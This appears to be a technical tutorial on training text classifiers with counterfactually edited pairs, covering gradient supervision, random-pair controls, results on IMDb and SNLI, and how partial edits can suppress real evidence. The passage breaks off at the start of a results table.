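# Training on pairs of original and counterfactually edited text: gradient, contrastive and consistency losses

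## Counterfactual pairs and what the pairing adds to the data

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data for text classifiers, models that assign texts labels from a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative". It consists of ordinary labelled texts and copies edited just enough that a different label becomes correct. Researchers make CAD because classifiers pick up shortcuts, or spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but are not a reason for it and fail elsewhere. A developer can add the edited copies to the training set as ordinary examples. Since 2020, several research groups have instead written training losses that also use the link between each copy and its original, and they report better accuracy on unfamiliar texts. But the copies alone help in some settings, so measuring what the link contributes requires careful comparisons.

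*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) includes a short IMDb review along with several machine-written edits of it. The reviewer calls the film "one of the worst movies I saw", says the actors are good but criticizes the "extremely bad screenplay and dialogues", and hopes there will be no sequel. The CORE editing program made the review positive by changing "worst" to "best", making the bad screenplay a good one, and having the reviewer hope for a sequel. Much of the rest stayed the same, including the good actors, the smiley and the misspelling "shoting". The two texts form a counterfactual pair, which consists of an original and a version edited only as much as the new label requires. Another program in the same comparison produced a positive text about screen tests and film history that shares almost nothing with the original. That text has the right label but doesn't work as the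 other half of a pair, because so much changed that comparing it with the original can't show which change mattered.

The editor intends the correct label to change in a label-flipping pair, like the two reviews, and to stay the same in a label-preserving pair. Swapping "movie" for "film" would preserve the label, as would changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor running late, if the task is unrelated to gender. A loss can push the model's outputs apart on label-flipping pairs and keep them close together on label-preserving pairs.

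Shortcuts are in the parts of a text that an editor would leave unchanged when flipping its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained linear classifiers on IMDb reviews and found that "horror" was among the strongest predictors of a negative label and "romantic" among the strongest predictors of a positive one, although a film's genre doesn't determine whether a review is favourable. They also deleted from the training reviews every span that human editors had changed, so that the remaining text would suit either label. A linear classifier trained on this text classified 57.8% of intact test reviews correctly, and a recurrent neural network 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, a pretrained language model, got 49.2%, so the remaining signal was weak and not every model learned it.

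Ordinary training does not prevent this. For an example $x$ with correct label $y$, the model assigns a probability to every label, and the cross-entropy loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$ is small when the probability of $y$ is high. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss on successive batches, which are small groups of examples processed together. Any word that helps lower the loss gains weight, whether or not it is a reason for the label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard training often relies on correlations such as dialect markers, which lowers accuracy on data from other sources.

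The simplest remedy is plain augmentation, which adds the edited texts to the training set as further labelled examples without recording which original each came from. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ becomes $\mathcal{D} \cup \{(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)\}$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ is an edited text and $\tilde{y}_i$ its new label. *Macro* (2026), a paper on counterfactual explanations in several languages, uses this method and keeps an edit only if a model assigns it the intended label. An editor who turns a negative horror review into a positive one has no reason to change the word "horror", so it now occurs once under each label and stops predicting either, even without a record of the pairs. In the linear models of Kaushik and colleagues, the genre words lost their weight once the training set held both versions.

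### The human-edited reviews and sentence pairs

Most later experiments on pair losses use two datasets that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For sentiment, they dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two workers. The workers were asked to revise the review so that it merited the opposite label and stayed coherent, without making unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected the revisions by hand, rejected about 2%, and dropped the 60 reviews for which no revision passed. For each of the remaining 2,440, they kept one revision at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

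The instruction to make "no unnecessary changes" still left workers many ways to edit a review. Of the positions that either of two workers changed in the same review, both changed only 25.5%, and this share fell from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest. Each edit is therefore one of many that would have worked, and the difference between an original and its edited version reflects both the words that matter and one worker's preferences. Those preferences also affect any loss that uses this difference as a guide.

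The other dataset concerns natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is assumed to be true (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The originals come from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs built on image captions. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", the hypothesis "Students are indoors" is an entailment, and a worker made it a contradiction by moving the students to a soccer field. Other workers kept the hypothesis and edited the premise. For example, "A woman uses a tool" follows if she is cutting something with scissors. A worker changed the premise so that she reads about scissors instead, and the dataset labels the result a contradiction. "Neutral" seems at least as good a label, since a person can use a tool while reading,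 so even human edits carry some doubtful labels.

Each original received four edits, because each of its two sentences was edited to fit each of the two other labels. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. This left 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits, of which 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits are for training. The premise edits address a known flaw of SNLI, which is that the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A recurrent network that saw only the hypotheses reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI after training on the full set, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. It reached 44.0% after training on the originals and edits, where the same hypothesis appears with different labels.

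Plain augmentation worked well for sentiment classification. BERT trained on 3,414 reviews, counting both originals and edits, scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Trained on the same number of unedited reviews, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%. Across five kinds of model and these three test sets, training with the edits gave the higher score in 14 of 15 comparisons. On ordinary IMDb reviews, BERT scored slightly lower with the edits (88.5%) than without (90.2%). The test sets did not hold equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison on balanced ones. Training with the edits gave the higher score in all twelve comparisons, but some margins shrank. For Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, the gain on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7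 points to 4.3, so part of the first result probably came from the imbalance.

Results are worse on natural language inference (NLI). The 2019 paper tested its NLI models only on SNLI and its own edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the 8,330 originals and edits and tested it on sentence pairs from other sources. It did no better than RoBERTa trained on an equal number of unedited SNLI examples. It did do better than RoBERTa trained on the 1,666 originals alone, which suggests that the edits helped mainly by adding more data. Edited copies repeat most of their originals' words, and the set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Huang and colleagues assume that writing a new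 example takes a worker about as long as editing an old one, in which case the two sets would cost about the same to collect.

These results come from older models such as BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and current models may not respond to the same edits in the same way. The data are still in use, though. *CoBA* (2025) uses plain augmentation with the human edits as a baseline, and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the SNLI edits to other languages as test data. Language models have also been given instructions like the workers'. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a minimal change to the premise and forbids any change to the hypothesis.

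### Test sets from elsewhere

Out-of-distribution accuracy is a model's accuracy, without further training, on datasets other than the one it was trained on. For sentiment, the usual datasets are the three above: Amazon reviews of goods such as appliances and software, tweets from a 2017 shared task, and Yelp reviews. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds SST-2, which is much closer to IMDb than the others because it consists of film reviews.

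For natural language inference, the main test set is MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text. Its two test halves, "matched" and "mismatched", differ in whether their sources also appear in MNLI's training data, but both are out of domain for a model trained on SNLI. Researchers also use diagnostic sets that target particular shortcuts or weaknesses. The Negation set appends "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which preserves the correct label but adds a word that models associate with contradiction. Huang and colleagues found that RoBERTa did worse on this set when trained on the human edits than when trained on the originals alone. The Spelling Error set adds misspellings, and the Word Overlap set targets models' tendency to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. In *UNMASK* (2026), 88.5% of MNLI training examples had more than two words common to premise and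 hypothesis, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average.

A model can have high out-of-distribution accuracy and still rely on shortcuts. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues point out that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews would fail on reviews of kitchen appliances but might hold for audiobooks, in which case ignoring genre would not improve a model's accuracy there.

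### Five training runs

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that plain augmentation discards the pairing signal, the information about which edited text belongs to which original. A training program loses this signal when it shuffles the examples. Cross-entropy does not use it anyway, because it scores each text separately, and the total over the dataset is the same however the texts are matched. To measure how much the signal helps, an experimenter needs five runs that differ by one thing at a time.

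| Run | Training texts | Batches | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | unedited texts, as many as originals and edits together | shuffled | cross-entropy |
| Shuffled edits | originals and edits | shuffled | cross-entropy |
| Paired batching | originals and edits | each edit beside its original | cross-entropy |
| Pair loss | originals and edits | each edit beside its original | cross-entropy plus a term computed from both members of a pair |
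| Random-pair control | originals and edits | random partners | the same as for the pair loss |

The performance gap between training on originals only and training with shuffled edits measures how much the edited texts themselves help, independent of pairing. The gap means little unless both conditions use the same number of examples, because the edits could otherwise help simply by adding data.

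Paired batching changes only which examples share an update, not the texts or the loss. This could matter because the gradients from words that an original and its edit share can cancel. For a linear classifier with all weights at zero, an original $x$ with label 1 and its edit $c$ with label 0 have a combined cross-entropy gradient of $-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - c)$, so the update moves only the weights of the edited words. In shuffled batches, this cancellation is spread over several updates and is only approximate, because the weights change in between. The gap between paired batching and shuffled edits measures this effect. Qiu and colleagues ran both arrangements, each with and without a contrastive loss, which draws same-label texts together in the model's internal representation and pushes different-label texts apart.

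Comparing paired batching with and without the pair loss measures the effect of the whole loss term, which includes more than the pairing signal. Almost any extra term regularizes a model somewhat, and that alone can help on unfamiliar data. The pair loss also adds settings to tune. Qiu and colleagues searched over a weight and a temperature for theirs, which gives their method more chances at a good validation score than plain cross-entropy gets.

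The random-pair control tests whether a gain comes from the pairing or just from the extra loss term, since it keeps the term and removes the true partners. If the loss works equally well on random pairs, the pairing did not cause the gain. If true pairs do better, the result is harder to interpret, because random partners can do harm. In the sentiment experiment of Teney and colleagues, the pair loss scored 81.6% on Amazon reviews with true pairs and 47.4%, about the same as guessing, with random pairs. Shuffled edits with no pair loss reached 80.8%, so the pair loss on true pairs added only 0.8 points, and most of the 34-point gap between true and random pairs reflects the harm done by random partners.

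## Gradient supervision: aligning the model's gradient with the edit

Teney and colleagues call their pair loss gradient supervision. It trains the model so that its output changes fastest in the direction from a text to its edited version. For a horror review edited from negative to positive, the model's score for "positive" should rise as the input moves from the old wording to the new, and should not depend on the genre.

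### The loss

A gradient can be computed only with respect to numbers, so the loss works on vectors such as embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural models first turn words into. Teney and colleagues use "input space" to mean a space of feature vectors, such as the output of a text encoder, rather than the words themselves. Their text models average the embeddings of a text's words. This gives every text a vector of the same size, so one can subtract an original from its edit even when the edit is longer.

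Write $x_i$ for the vector of the original, $x_j$ for the vector of its edit and $f(x)$ for the model's output, say the probability of "positive". The gradient $g_i = \nabla_x f(x_i)$ points in the direction in which the output rises fastest from $x_i$. The target is the step to the edit, $\hat{g}_i = x_j - x_i$, and the loss compares the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g_i \cdot \hat{g}_i}{\|g_i\|\,\|\hat{g}_i\|}$$

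The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Because the cosine ignores length, this term constrains only the gradient's direction, and the cross-entropy loss still determines how steeply the output changes. Training minimizes the sum $\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{GS}$, where the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

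### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model reduces each review to two numbers, one for how favourable the wording is and one for how much horror the film contains. An unfavourable review of a horror film is $x_i = (-1, 1)$. A worker makes the wording favourable and leaves the amount of horror unchanged, so the edited review is $x_j = (1, 1)$ and the target for the gradient is $x_j - x_i = (2, 0)$.

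Suppose two linear classifiers each compute a logit, $w \cdot x + b$, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of "positive". Classifier A has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and constant $b = 1$, so more horror lowers its logit. Classifier B has $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so horror has no effect. Both give the original a logit of −2 and the edit a logit of 2, or probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, so both have a cross-entropy of 0.13 per text. Because the amount of horror is 1 in both texts, A's constant cancels its effect, and cross-entropy doesn't distinguish A from B without reviews that contain other amounts of horror.

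The gradient loss tells them apart on this one pair. In a linear classifier the gradient has the direction of $w$ at every text. For A the cosine is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 2 + (-1) \cdot 0}{\sqrt{5} \cdot 2} = 0.894,$$

so the loss is 0.106, while for B it is 0. One gradient-descent step of size 1 on this loss moves A's weights from $(2, -1)$ to about $(2.09, -0.82)$, which shrinks the weight on horror. That weight matters on a new text such as $(0.4, 2)$, a mildly favourable review of a very gory film. A gives it a logit of −0.2 and labels it negative. B gives it 0.8 and labels it positive.

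Real edits are less precise. If the worker had also cut a remark about one of the scares, the edit might be $(1, 0.5)$ and the target $(2, -0.5)$. Classifier B would then have a loss of 0.03, and only weights proportional to $(2, -0.5)$, which count horror slightly against a film, would bring the loss to 0. The loss treats everything the worker changed as a reason for the label. Over many pairs, these extra changes cancel out if they point in different directions, but not if workers tend to make the same one.

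### Signs, several labels and the cost

In the example the original was negative. If $x_i$ is the positive text, moving towards its edit should lower the probability of "positive", so the gradient should point away from the edit. The formula that Teney and colleagues print does not include this change of sign. Applied literally to both reviews in the example, it gives classifier A a loss of 0.106 at the negative text and 1.894 at the positive one. These sum to 2, as they would for any linear classifier, so the term would have no effect on training one. To work, the loss must use the vector from the negative text to the positive one, whichever was the original. Multiplying $x_j - x_i$ by $y_j - y_i$, with labels 0 and 1, gives this vector.

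With three labels, as in natural language inference, the model computes one logit per label, and a softmax turns these into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of "contradiction" can therefore rise merely because the logit for "entailment" fell. To avoid this, Teney and colleagues take the gradient of a single logit, and only for a class of which they have a positive example. If a worker turned an entailment into a contradiction, the contradiction logit should rise along the step from original to edit, and the entailment logit should rise along the step back. The loss is not applied to the neutral logit, because the pair contains no neutral example.

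Gradient supervision requires differentiating twice. An ordinary training step runs the batch forward through the model and then runs one backpropagation, which computes how each parameter affects the loss. Gradient supervision also needs a backpropagation down to the input to obtain $g_i$. Since its loss is a function of $g_i$, the program must then compute how each parameter affects $g_i$, which involves second derivatives. Teney and colleagues count two extra backpropagations through the whole model per batch, making three instead of one. The extra computation is trivial for a linear classifier on averaged embeddings but would be substantial for a large language model, and the program would also have to keep the first backward pass in memory to differentiate through it.

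### The Taylor argument, and whether edited texts lie close together

Teney and colleagues justify the loss with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there:

$$f(x_j) = f(x_i) + \nabla f(x_i) \cdot (x_j - x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_j - x_i)^\top H\,(x_j - x_i) + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x_i$. The published equation has the difference the wrong way round, as $x_i - x_j$. The argument is that counterfactual texts differ minimally by definition, so the square and higher powers of the distance between them are negligible and only the slope term remains. The change in output is then the dot product of the gradient and the edit. For a gradient of a given length, that product is largest when the gradient points along the edit, and a large change is desirable because the two texts have different labels.

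However, the later terms can be large even when the two texts are close together. Suppose a sigmoid classifier with a linear logit gives the original a probability of 0.1 and the edit 0.9, which is roughly what training aims for. The slope term then predicts a rise of 0.40, half of the actual 0.80, while the curvature term is 0.70, larger than the slope term. These figures don't depend on the distance between the texts. If the texts were ten times closer together, the classifier would need weights ten times larger to give the same probabilities, and every term would be unchanged.

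The argument works better for the logit. A linear classifier's logit has no curvature, so the expansion is exact at any distance. The NLI models in these experiments stack linear layers with ReLUs, which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero. Such a network's logit is linear within each of many regions of its input space, so the expansion is exact if the original and the edit fall in the same region. The argument therefore needs the logit to be nearly linear between the two texts, which a small edit makes more likely but does not guarantee.

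The distance between the texts also depends on their length. The instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers keep edits small to a reader, and Teney and colleagues define a minimal change "in a semantic sense", but the expansion needs a small change in embedding space. When a model averages embeddings, replacing one word in a 32-word text moves the text's vector by a thirty-second of the distance between the old word's embedding and the new one's. In a three-word hypothesis such as "Students are indoors", it moves the vector by a third of that distance. The approximation is therefore probably worst on the short sentences of NLI.

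Another gap in the argument is that flipping the label does not require alignment. Classifier A separates the pair as well as B does, even though its gradient is 27 degrees off the edit. With perfect alignment, the output no longer responds to changes perpendicular to the edit, including changes to the words the worker left alone. This helps when those words are shortcuts, but the loss also suppresses any real evidence they carry.

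### Results on edited reviews and sentence pairs

The text models in Teney and colleagues' 2020 experiments were small even for their time. For sentiment, they kept the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each review, averaged embeddings of size 50 over a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and put a linear classifier on top. They trained this model from scratch on the 3,414 original and edited reviews. For NLI, they used frozen GloVe embeddings, a standard set of pretrained word vectors, which they projected and averaged separately for premise and hypothesis, then passed through three hidden layers. They trained six copies of each model and averaged their logits to reduce noise. They tuned the baseline first and then the weight of the gradient loss, both on validation data. The best weight was 20 for sentiment and 0.01 for NLI.

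If a worker's first change comes after the 32-token cutoff, trimming leaves the original and its edit as identical texts with opposite labels. Their difference is then zero, so the cosine is undefined.

All figures in the table are accuracies in percent. The Amazon, Twitter, Yelp and MNLI columns give out-of-distribution accuracy. The last row comes from models that could learn nothing useful from their training data.

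| Training run | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 42.0 | 59.0 | 46.0 |
| Plain augmentation | 82.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 39.1 | 57.8 | 42.4 |
| Gradient loss, true pairs | 83.8 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 44.4 | 61.2 | 46.8 |
| Gradient loss, random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 40.4 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
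| Chance | 47.7 | 49.2 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 31.9 |

Accuracy on edited IMDb reviews was 55.3% after training on originals only, 88.7% with the edits added, and 91.2% with the gradient loss as well. The edits therefore added 33.4 points and the loss 2.5, which is about twelve of the 488 edited reviews in the test set. On the three outside sentiment sets, the loss added between 0.8 and 2.3 points. Each of these sets was a random sample of 2,000 texts, so chance variation in a single accuracy figure is around one point. The gains are small but all positive, so the loss probably helps. It is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs, because each row reports a single ensemble.

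The result for sentiment also tests less than the general argument suggests. The classifier on top of the averaged embeddings is linear, so its gradient has one direction for all texts, and the loss cannot shape a decision boundary locally around each pair. For a linear classifier the total loss over $N$ pairs is

$$N - \frac{w}{\|w\|} \cdot \sum_k \frac{d_k}{\|d_k\|},$$

where $d_k$ is the step from the negative to the positive text of pair $k$. It is smallest when $w$ points along the sum of the normalized steps. In effect the loss gives the classifier the average direction of the edits, with every pair counting equally however many words the worker changed. A weight of 20 makes this term dominant, since it can then be as large as 40 per text while cross-entropy starts at about 0.7. Training also adjusts the embeddings, so the model can lower the loss by moving word vectors until the edits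 line up.

The models barely worked on NLI, where chance is about a third. The gradient loss with true pairs gave 44.4% accuracy on original SNLI pairs and 46.8% on MNLI. Training only on originals gave 46.0% on MNLI, and plain augmentation lowered this to 42.4%, which Teney and colleagues attribute to unnatural edited sentences. The model trained only on originals scored 59.0% on edited pairs and 42.0% on the originals. One would expect the reverse, and Teney and colleagues don't explain it. I would not put much weight on differences of a point or two here.

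### The random-pair control

With random partners, the sentiment model's accuracy fell to 49.2% on original IMDb reviews and 52.0% on edited ones, a collapse similar to the one on Amazon reviews. Teney and colleagues read this as confirmation that the useful signal comes from the true relations between examples. However, the control changed more than the partners, so the random pairing may not be the only cause of the collapse.

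A linear classifier could still learn from random partners if they had the opposite label. Suppose each negative review were paired with a random positive review, with the step always running from negative to positive. The sum of the steps would still point roughly from the negative reviews to the positive ones, and a classifier with that direction should do far better than guessing. A fall to chance suggests that the random pairing ignored the labels, so that about half the pairs joined two reviews with the same label and had no correct direction. The 2020 experiments don't include a control with random partners of the opposite label, which would have isolated the value of the minimal edit.

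The weight of the gradient loss also matters. On validation data, the model trained with random pairs reached 50.8% accuracy, while the same model without the gradient loss reached 85.7%. Tuning the weight separately for random pairs would have recovered most of that gap by choosing a value near zero, so the researchers apparently kept the weight of 20 that suited true pairs. The result therefore shows how much a heavily weighted loss can harm a model when its targets are noise. Tweets are an exception, at 61.2% with random pairs. A model that gives nearly every text the same label could reach that accuracy if about 61% of the sampled tweets had that label, in which case the other runs on tweets were not far above this baseline.

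The NLI control gave a different result. On MNLI, plain augmentation scored 42.4%, the loss with random pairs 45.7%, and the loss with true pairs 46.8%, so random pairs produced three quarters of the gain (3.3 of 4.4 points). On the SNLI test sets, they produced only about a quarter of it (1.3 of 5.3 points on original examples and 0.8 of 3.4 on edited ones). Correct pairing seems to have helped mostly on data like the training set, and less on unfamiliar text, where the method is supposed to help.

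With a weight of 0.01, the gradient term adds at most 0.02 to the loss per text, so wrong targets could do little harm. It is harder to explain why the term changed accuracy by three or four points. A small penalty can matter if its gradient is large where the model's weights are small, and the term may have acted as a mild general regularizer. Differences between training runs could also produce part of the gap.

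Images give a third pattern, in which random pairs made almost no difference. On COCO, a collection of photographs, the task is to list the objects present, and the edited photographs have an object painted out. On edited photographs with combinations of objects absent from the training data, mean average precision (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 56.0 with plain augmentation, 57.7 with true pairs and 56.1 with random pairs. The 1.7-point gain from true pairs is the cleanest evidence in the paper that the pairing itself helps. The loss was less reliable in visual question answering. Adding it to the weaker of two baseline models lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 44.7% on the main test set and from 40.6% to 38.3% on a test set that showed only the relevant parts of each image.

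### The 2024 re-run on pretrained encoders

Teney and colleagues named simple models and little data as limits of their text experiments, and left larger language models to future work. Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran the loss as a baseline for their own method on four pretrained models of 110 to 250 million parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, SBERT (a BERT variant that produces sentence representations) and T5. They call gradient supervision CFGSL and plain augmentation with the human edits HCAD. Each figure below is the accuracy averaged over four out-of-distribution test sets and ten training runs for sentiment, and over five such test sets and seven runs for NLI.

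| Model | Sentiment, HCAD | Sentiment, CFGSL | Change | NLI, HCAD | NLI, CFGSL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.34 | 86.61 | +0.27 | 52.69 | 54.20 | +1.51 |
| RoBERTa | 87.65 | 88.15 | +0.50 | 63.82 | 65.06 | +1.24 |
| SBERT | 85.14 | 84.34 | −0.80 | 51.57 | 51.72 | +0.15 |
| T5 | 88.12 | 86.18 | −1.94 | 63.74 | 63.18 | −0.56 |

Accuracy rose in five of the eight comparisons and fell in three, with a mean change of 0.05 points. The CFGSL runs also placed each original and its edit in the same batch, so these differences include any effect of paired batching.

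The strongest evidence for the loss comes from BERT on NLI. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points or more on both halves of MNLI, by 2.4 on the Spelling Error set and by 3.7 on the Word Overlap set, but fell by 1.6 on the Negation set. RoBERTa's gain on NLI is less convincing because it comes almost entirely from the Negation set, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 51.4%. Accuracy on that set varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points for plain augmentation. Over the other four sets, RoBERTa's average gain is 0.15 points, and its accuracy on Word Overlap fell by 2.6.

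T5 did worst. Its sentiment accuracy fell by 4.1 points on tweets and 3.4 on SST-2, and the standard deviations on those two sets roughly doubled. On ordinary IMDb reviews, the standard deviation across runs was 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 for plain augmentation, so some runs must have performed very badly. These results are consistent with the gradient loss being sensitive to its weight. The two weights in the 2020 experiments differ by a factor of 2,000, and a weight that suits one model and task could easily make the gradient loss overwhelm cross-entropy in another.

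In both papers, adding edits lowered NLI accuracy, and gradient supervision raised it to slightly above that of a model trained without edits. In 2020 this happened on MNLI with human edits, compared with a model trained only on the originals. In 2024, RoBERTa's average on the NLI test sets was 64.65% with the same number of unedited examples, 63.82% with the edits and 65.06% with the gradient loss. So on NLI the loss mostly made up for the accuracy lost to the edits, and collecting more ordinary examples instead would have given a result within half a point of it. These models, too, predate 2025 and are far smaller than current ones.

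*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) takes up the geometric idea with a different training objective, and describes gradient supervision as related work. During training, the method picks some inputs and changes each one by gradient descent until the model assigns it a different class, rather than starting from human edits. One added loss term contrasts these generated inputs with real examples of that class, and another uses the partly changed inputs as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool the model. The developer can also declare a feature off limits. For example, when a bank classifies loan applicants by debt and age, putting age off limits tilts the decision boundary so that the classifier depends less on it, much as the weight on horror shrank in the example above. The method aims to give people explanations they can act on, and the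 paper reports that the average change needed to reach a different decision is 19% smaller when some features are off limits.

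## Why edited pairs can teach a model to use only the edited words

A review usually contains several reasons for its label, and a worker who avoids unnecessary changes may edit only some of them. The unedited reasons then appear under both labels, just as the word "horror" does, and a model trained on the pairs learns to ignore them too. This is the main objection to training on label-flipping pairs, and it applies to both plain augmentation and gradient supervision.

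### A worked example

Suppose two features of a review are both real reasons for its label. Feature $a$ is the reviewer's overall verdict and $b$ is the reviewer's opinion of the acting. Each is 1 if favourable and −1 if not. The training set has one favourable and one unfavourable review. A worker flips each review's label by rewriting the verdict, leaving the remarks about the acting unchanged.

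| Text | $a$ (verdict) | $b$ (acting) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit of original 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Original 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edit of original 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the originals $b$ equals the label, and in the edits it is the opposite, so over the four texts it carries no information about the label. Suppose we fit a linear model $w_a a + w_b b$ by least squares. Because the products $ab$ sum to zero, each weight is the sum of feature times label, divided by 4, so $w_a = 4/4 = 1$ and $w_b = 0/4 = 0$.

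Cross-entropy gives $b$ no weight either. Its total over the four texts is

$$2\log\left(1 + e^{-(w_a + w_b)}\right) + 2\log\left(1 + e^{-(w_a - w_b)}\right),$$

and for any $w_a$ this is smallest at $w_b = 0$, because a weight on $b$ that helps with the originals hurts more on the edits. Qiu and colleagues make a less exact version of this argument to motivate their contrastive loss.

The two originals alone don't distinguish $a$ from $b$, so the least-squares solution with the smallest weights puts 0.5 on each. A new review that praises the acting but gives no verdict has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The model trained only on the originals outputs 0.5 and labels the review positive, while the model trained with the edits outputs 0, which favours neither label.

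Gradient supervision has the same effect. In both pairs, the step from the negative text to the positive one is $(2, 0)$. Weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ have a cosine of 0.71 with that step, so their loss is 0.29, while weights of $(1, 0)$ have a loss of 0. The loss removes the weight on the acting by the same arithmetic that removed the weight on horror in the earlier example. Nothing in these four texts distinguishes a shortcut from an unedited reason, since both stay constant within a pair.

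If two more workers had flipped the labels of the same originals by rewriting the remarks about the acting and leaving the verdict unchanged, least squares over all eight texts would give each feature a weight of 0.5. The harm from training on edited pairs therefore depends on how varied the edits are across the whole dataset.

### The account in favour of the edits

Kaushik and colleagues' 2020 paper on why the edits work uses a small causal model with no feature like $b$. A hidden factor $z$ influences two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but only $x_1$ influences the label $y$. If every coefficient and every variance is 1, then $x_1 = z + u_1$, $x_2 = z + u_2$ and $y = x_1 + u_y$, where the $u$ terms are independent noise. Least squares puts a weight of 1 on $x_1$ and 0 on the shortcut $x_2$, even though $x_2$ correlates with the label.

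The model starts to put weight on the shortcut $x_2$ when $x_1$ is measured with noise. If the noise has variance 1, the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.6 and 0.2, and as the noise grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a deep network trained on limited data is in a similar position, because it has only an imperfect representation of the features that matter. If an editor flips $x_1$ in every example, this breaks the link between $x_1$ and $z$, and so the link between $x_2$ and the label. The weight on $x_2$ is then 0 even when $x_1$ is noisy.

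The model implies that if the edited words are the real reasons for the labels, replacing them with random words in the training data should hurt most on unfamiliar texts, and replacing the other words should hurt less there or even help. A support vector machine, a linear classifier, trained on the 1,707 original reviews scored 87.8% on IMDb and 79.9% on Yelp. Replacing all the edited spans with random words lowered its score by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered its IMDb score by about 10 points but raised its Yelp score by 1.5, as predicted.

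BERT fits the prediction less well. It lost 31.4 points on Yelp when noise replaced the edited words and 13.6 when noise replaced the others. If the unedited words held only shortcuts, replacing them should not have caused so large a drop. But random words also disrupt the sentences, and BERT depends on word order, so the drop is at most weak evidence that the unedited words held real reasons for the label.

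The causal account explains why edits remove shortcuts, on the assumption that the editor changes everything that causes the label.

### Edits that cover only part of the evidence

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example of how edited pairs can teach a model to use only the edited words. The premise describes a lady standing beside her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. A Naive Bayes classifier trained on this pair would give weight only to the verbs, so it would miss a contradiction created by changing "two children" to "three children".

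To measure the harm, they use a linear model with Gaussian features. Some features are real reasons for the label, and others are shortcuts that lose their link to the label at test time. In their main case, the shortcuts are as strong as all the real features together. The mean of all the real features has length 1, and $m$, the share of the real evidence that the edits change, is the squared length of the edited features' mean. The error is the average squared difference between a model's output and the output of an ideal model that uses all the real features and no shortcuts.

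For a model trained on the originals the error is 1/6. Joshi and He conclude that the edits make matters worse whenever $m$ is below about 0.77. Their proof, though, leaves out the covariance between edited and unedited real features, which is not zero because both depend on the label. With that term restored, the error after training with the edits is

$$\frac{1 - m}{2(1 + m)},$$

which is above 1/6 only when $m$ is below 0.5. So in this setting the edits help if they cover more than half of the real evidence, a much easier condition to meet than 77%.

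They sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as swapping a word, inserting words or replacing a phrase. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on pairs of every type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five samples of the training data.

| Trained on | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
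|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
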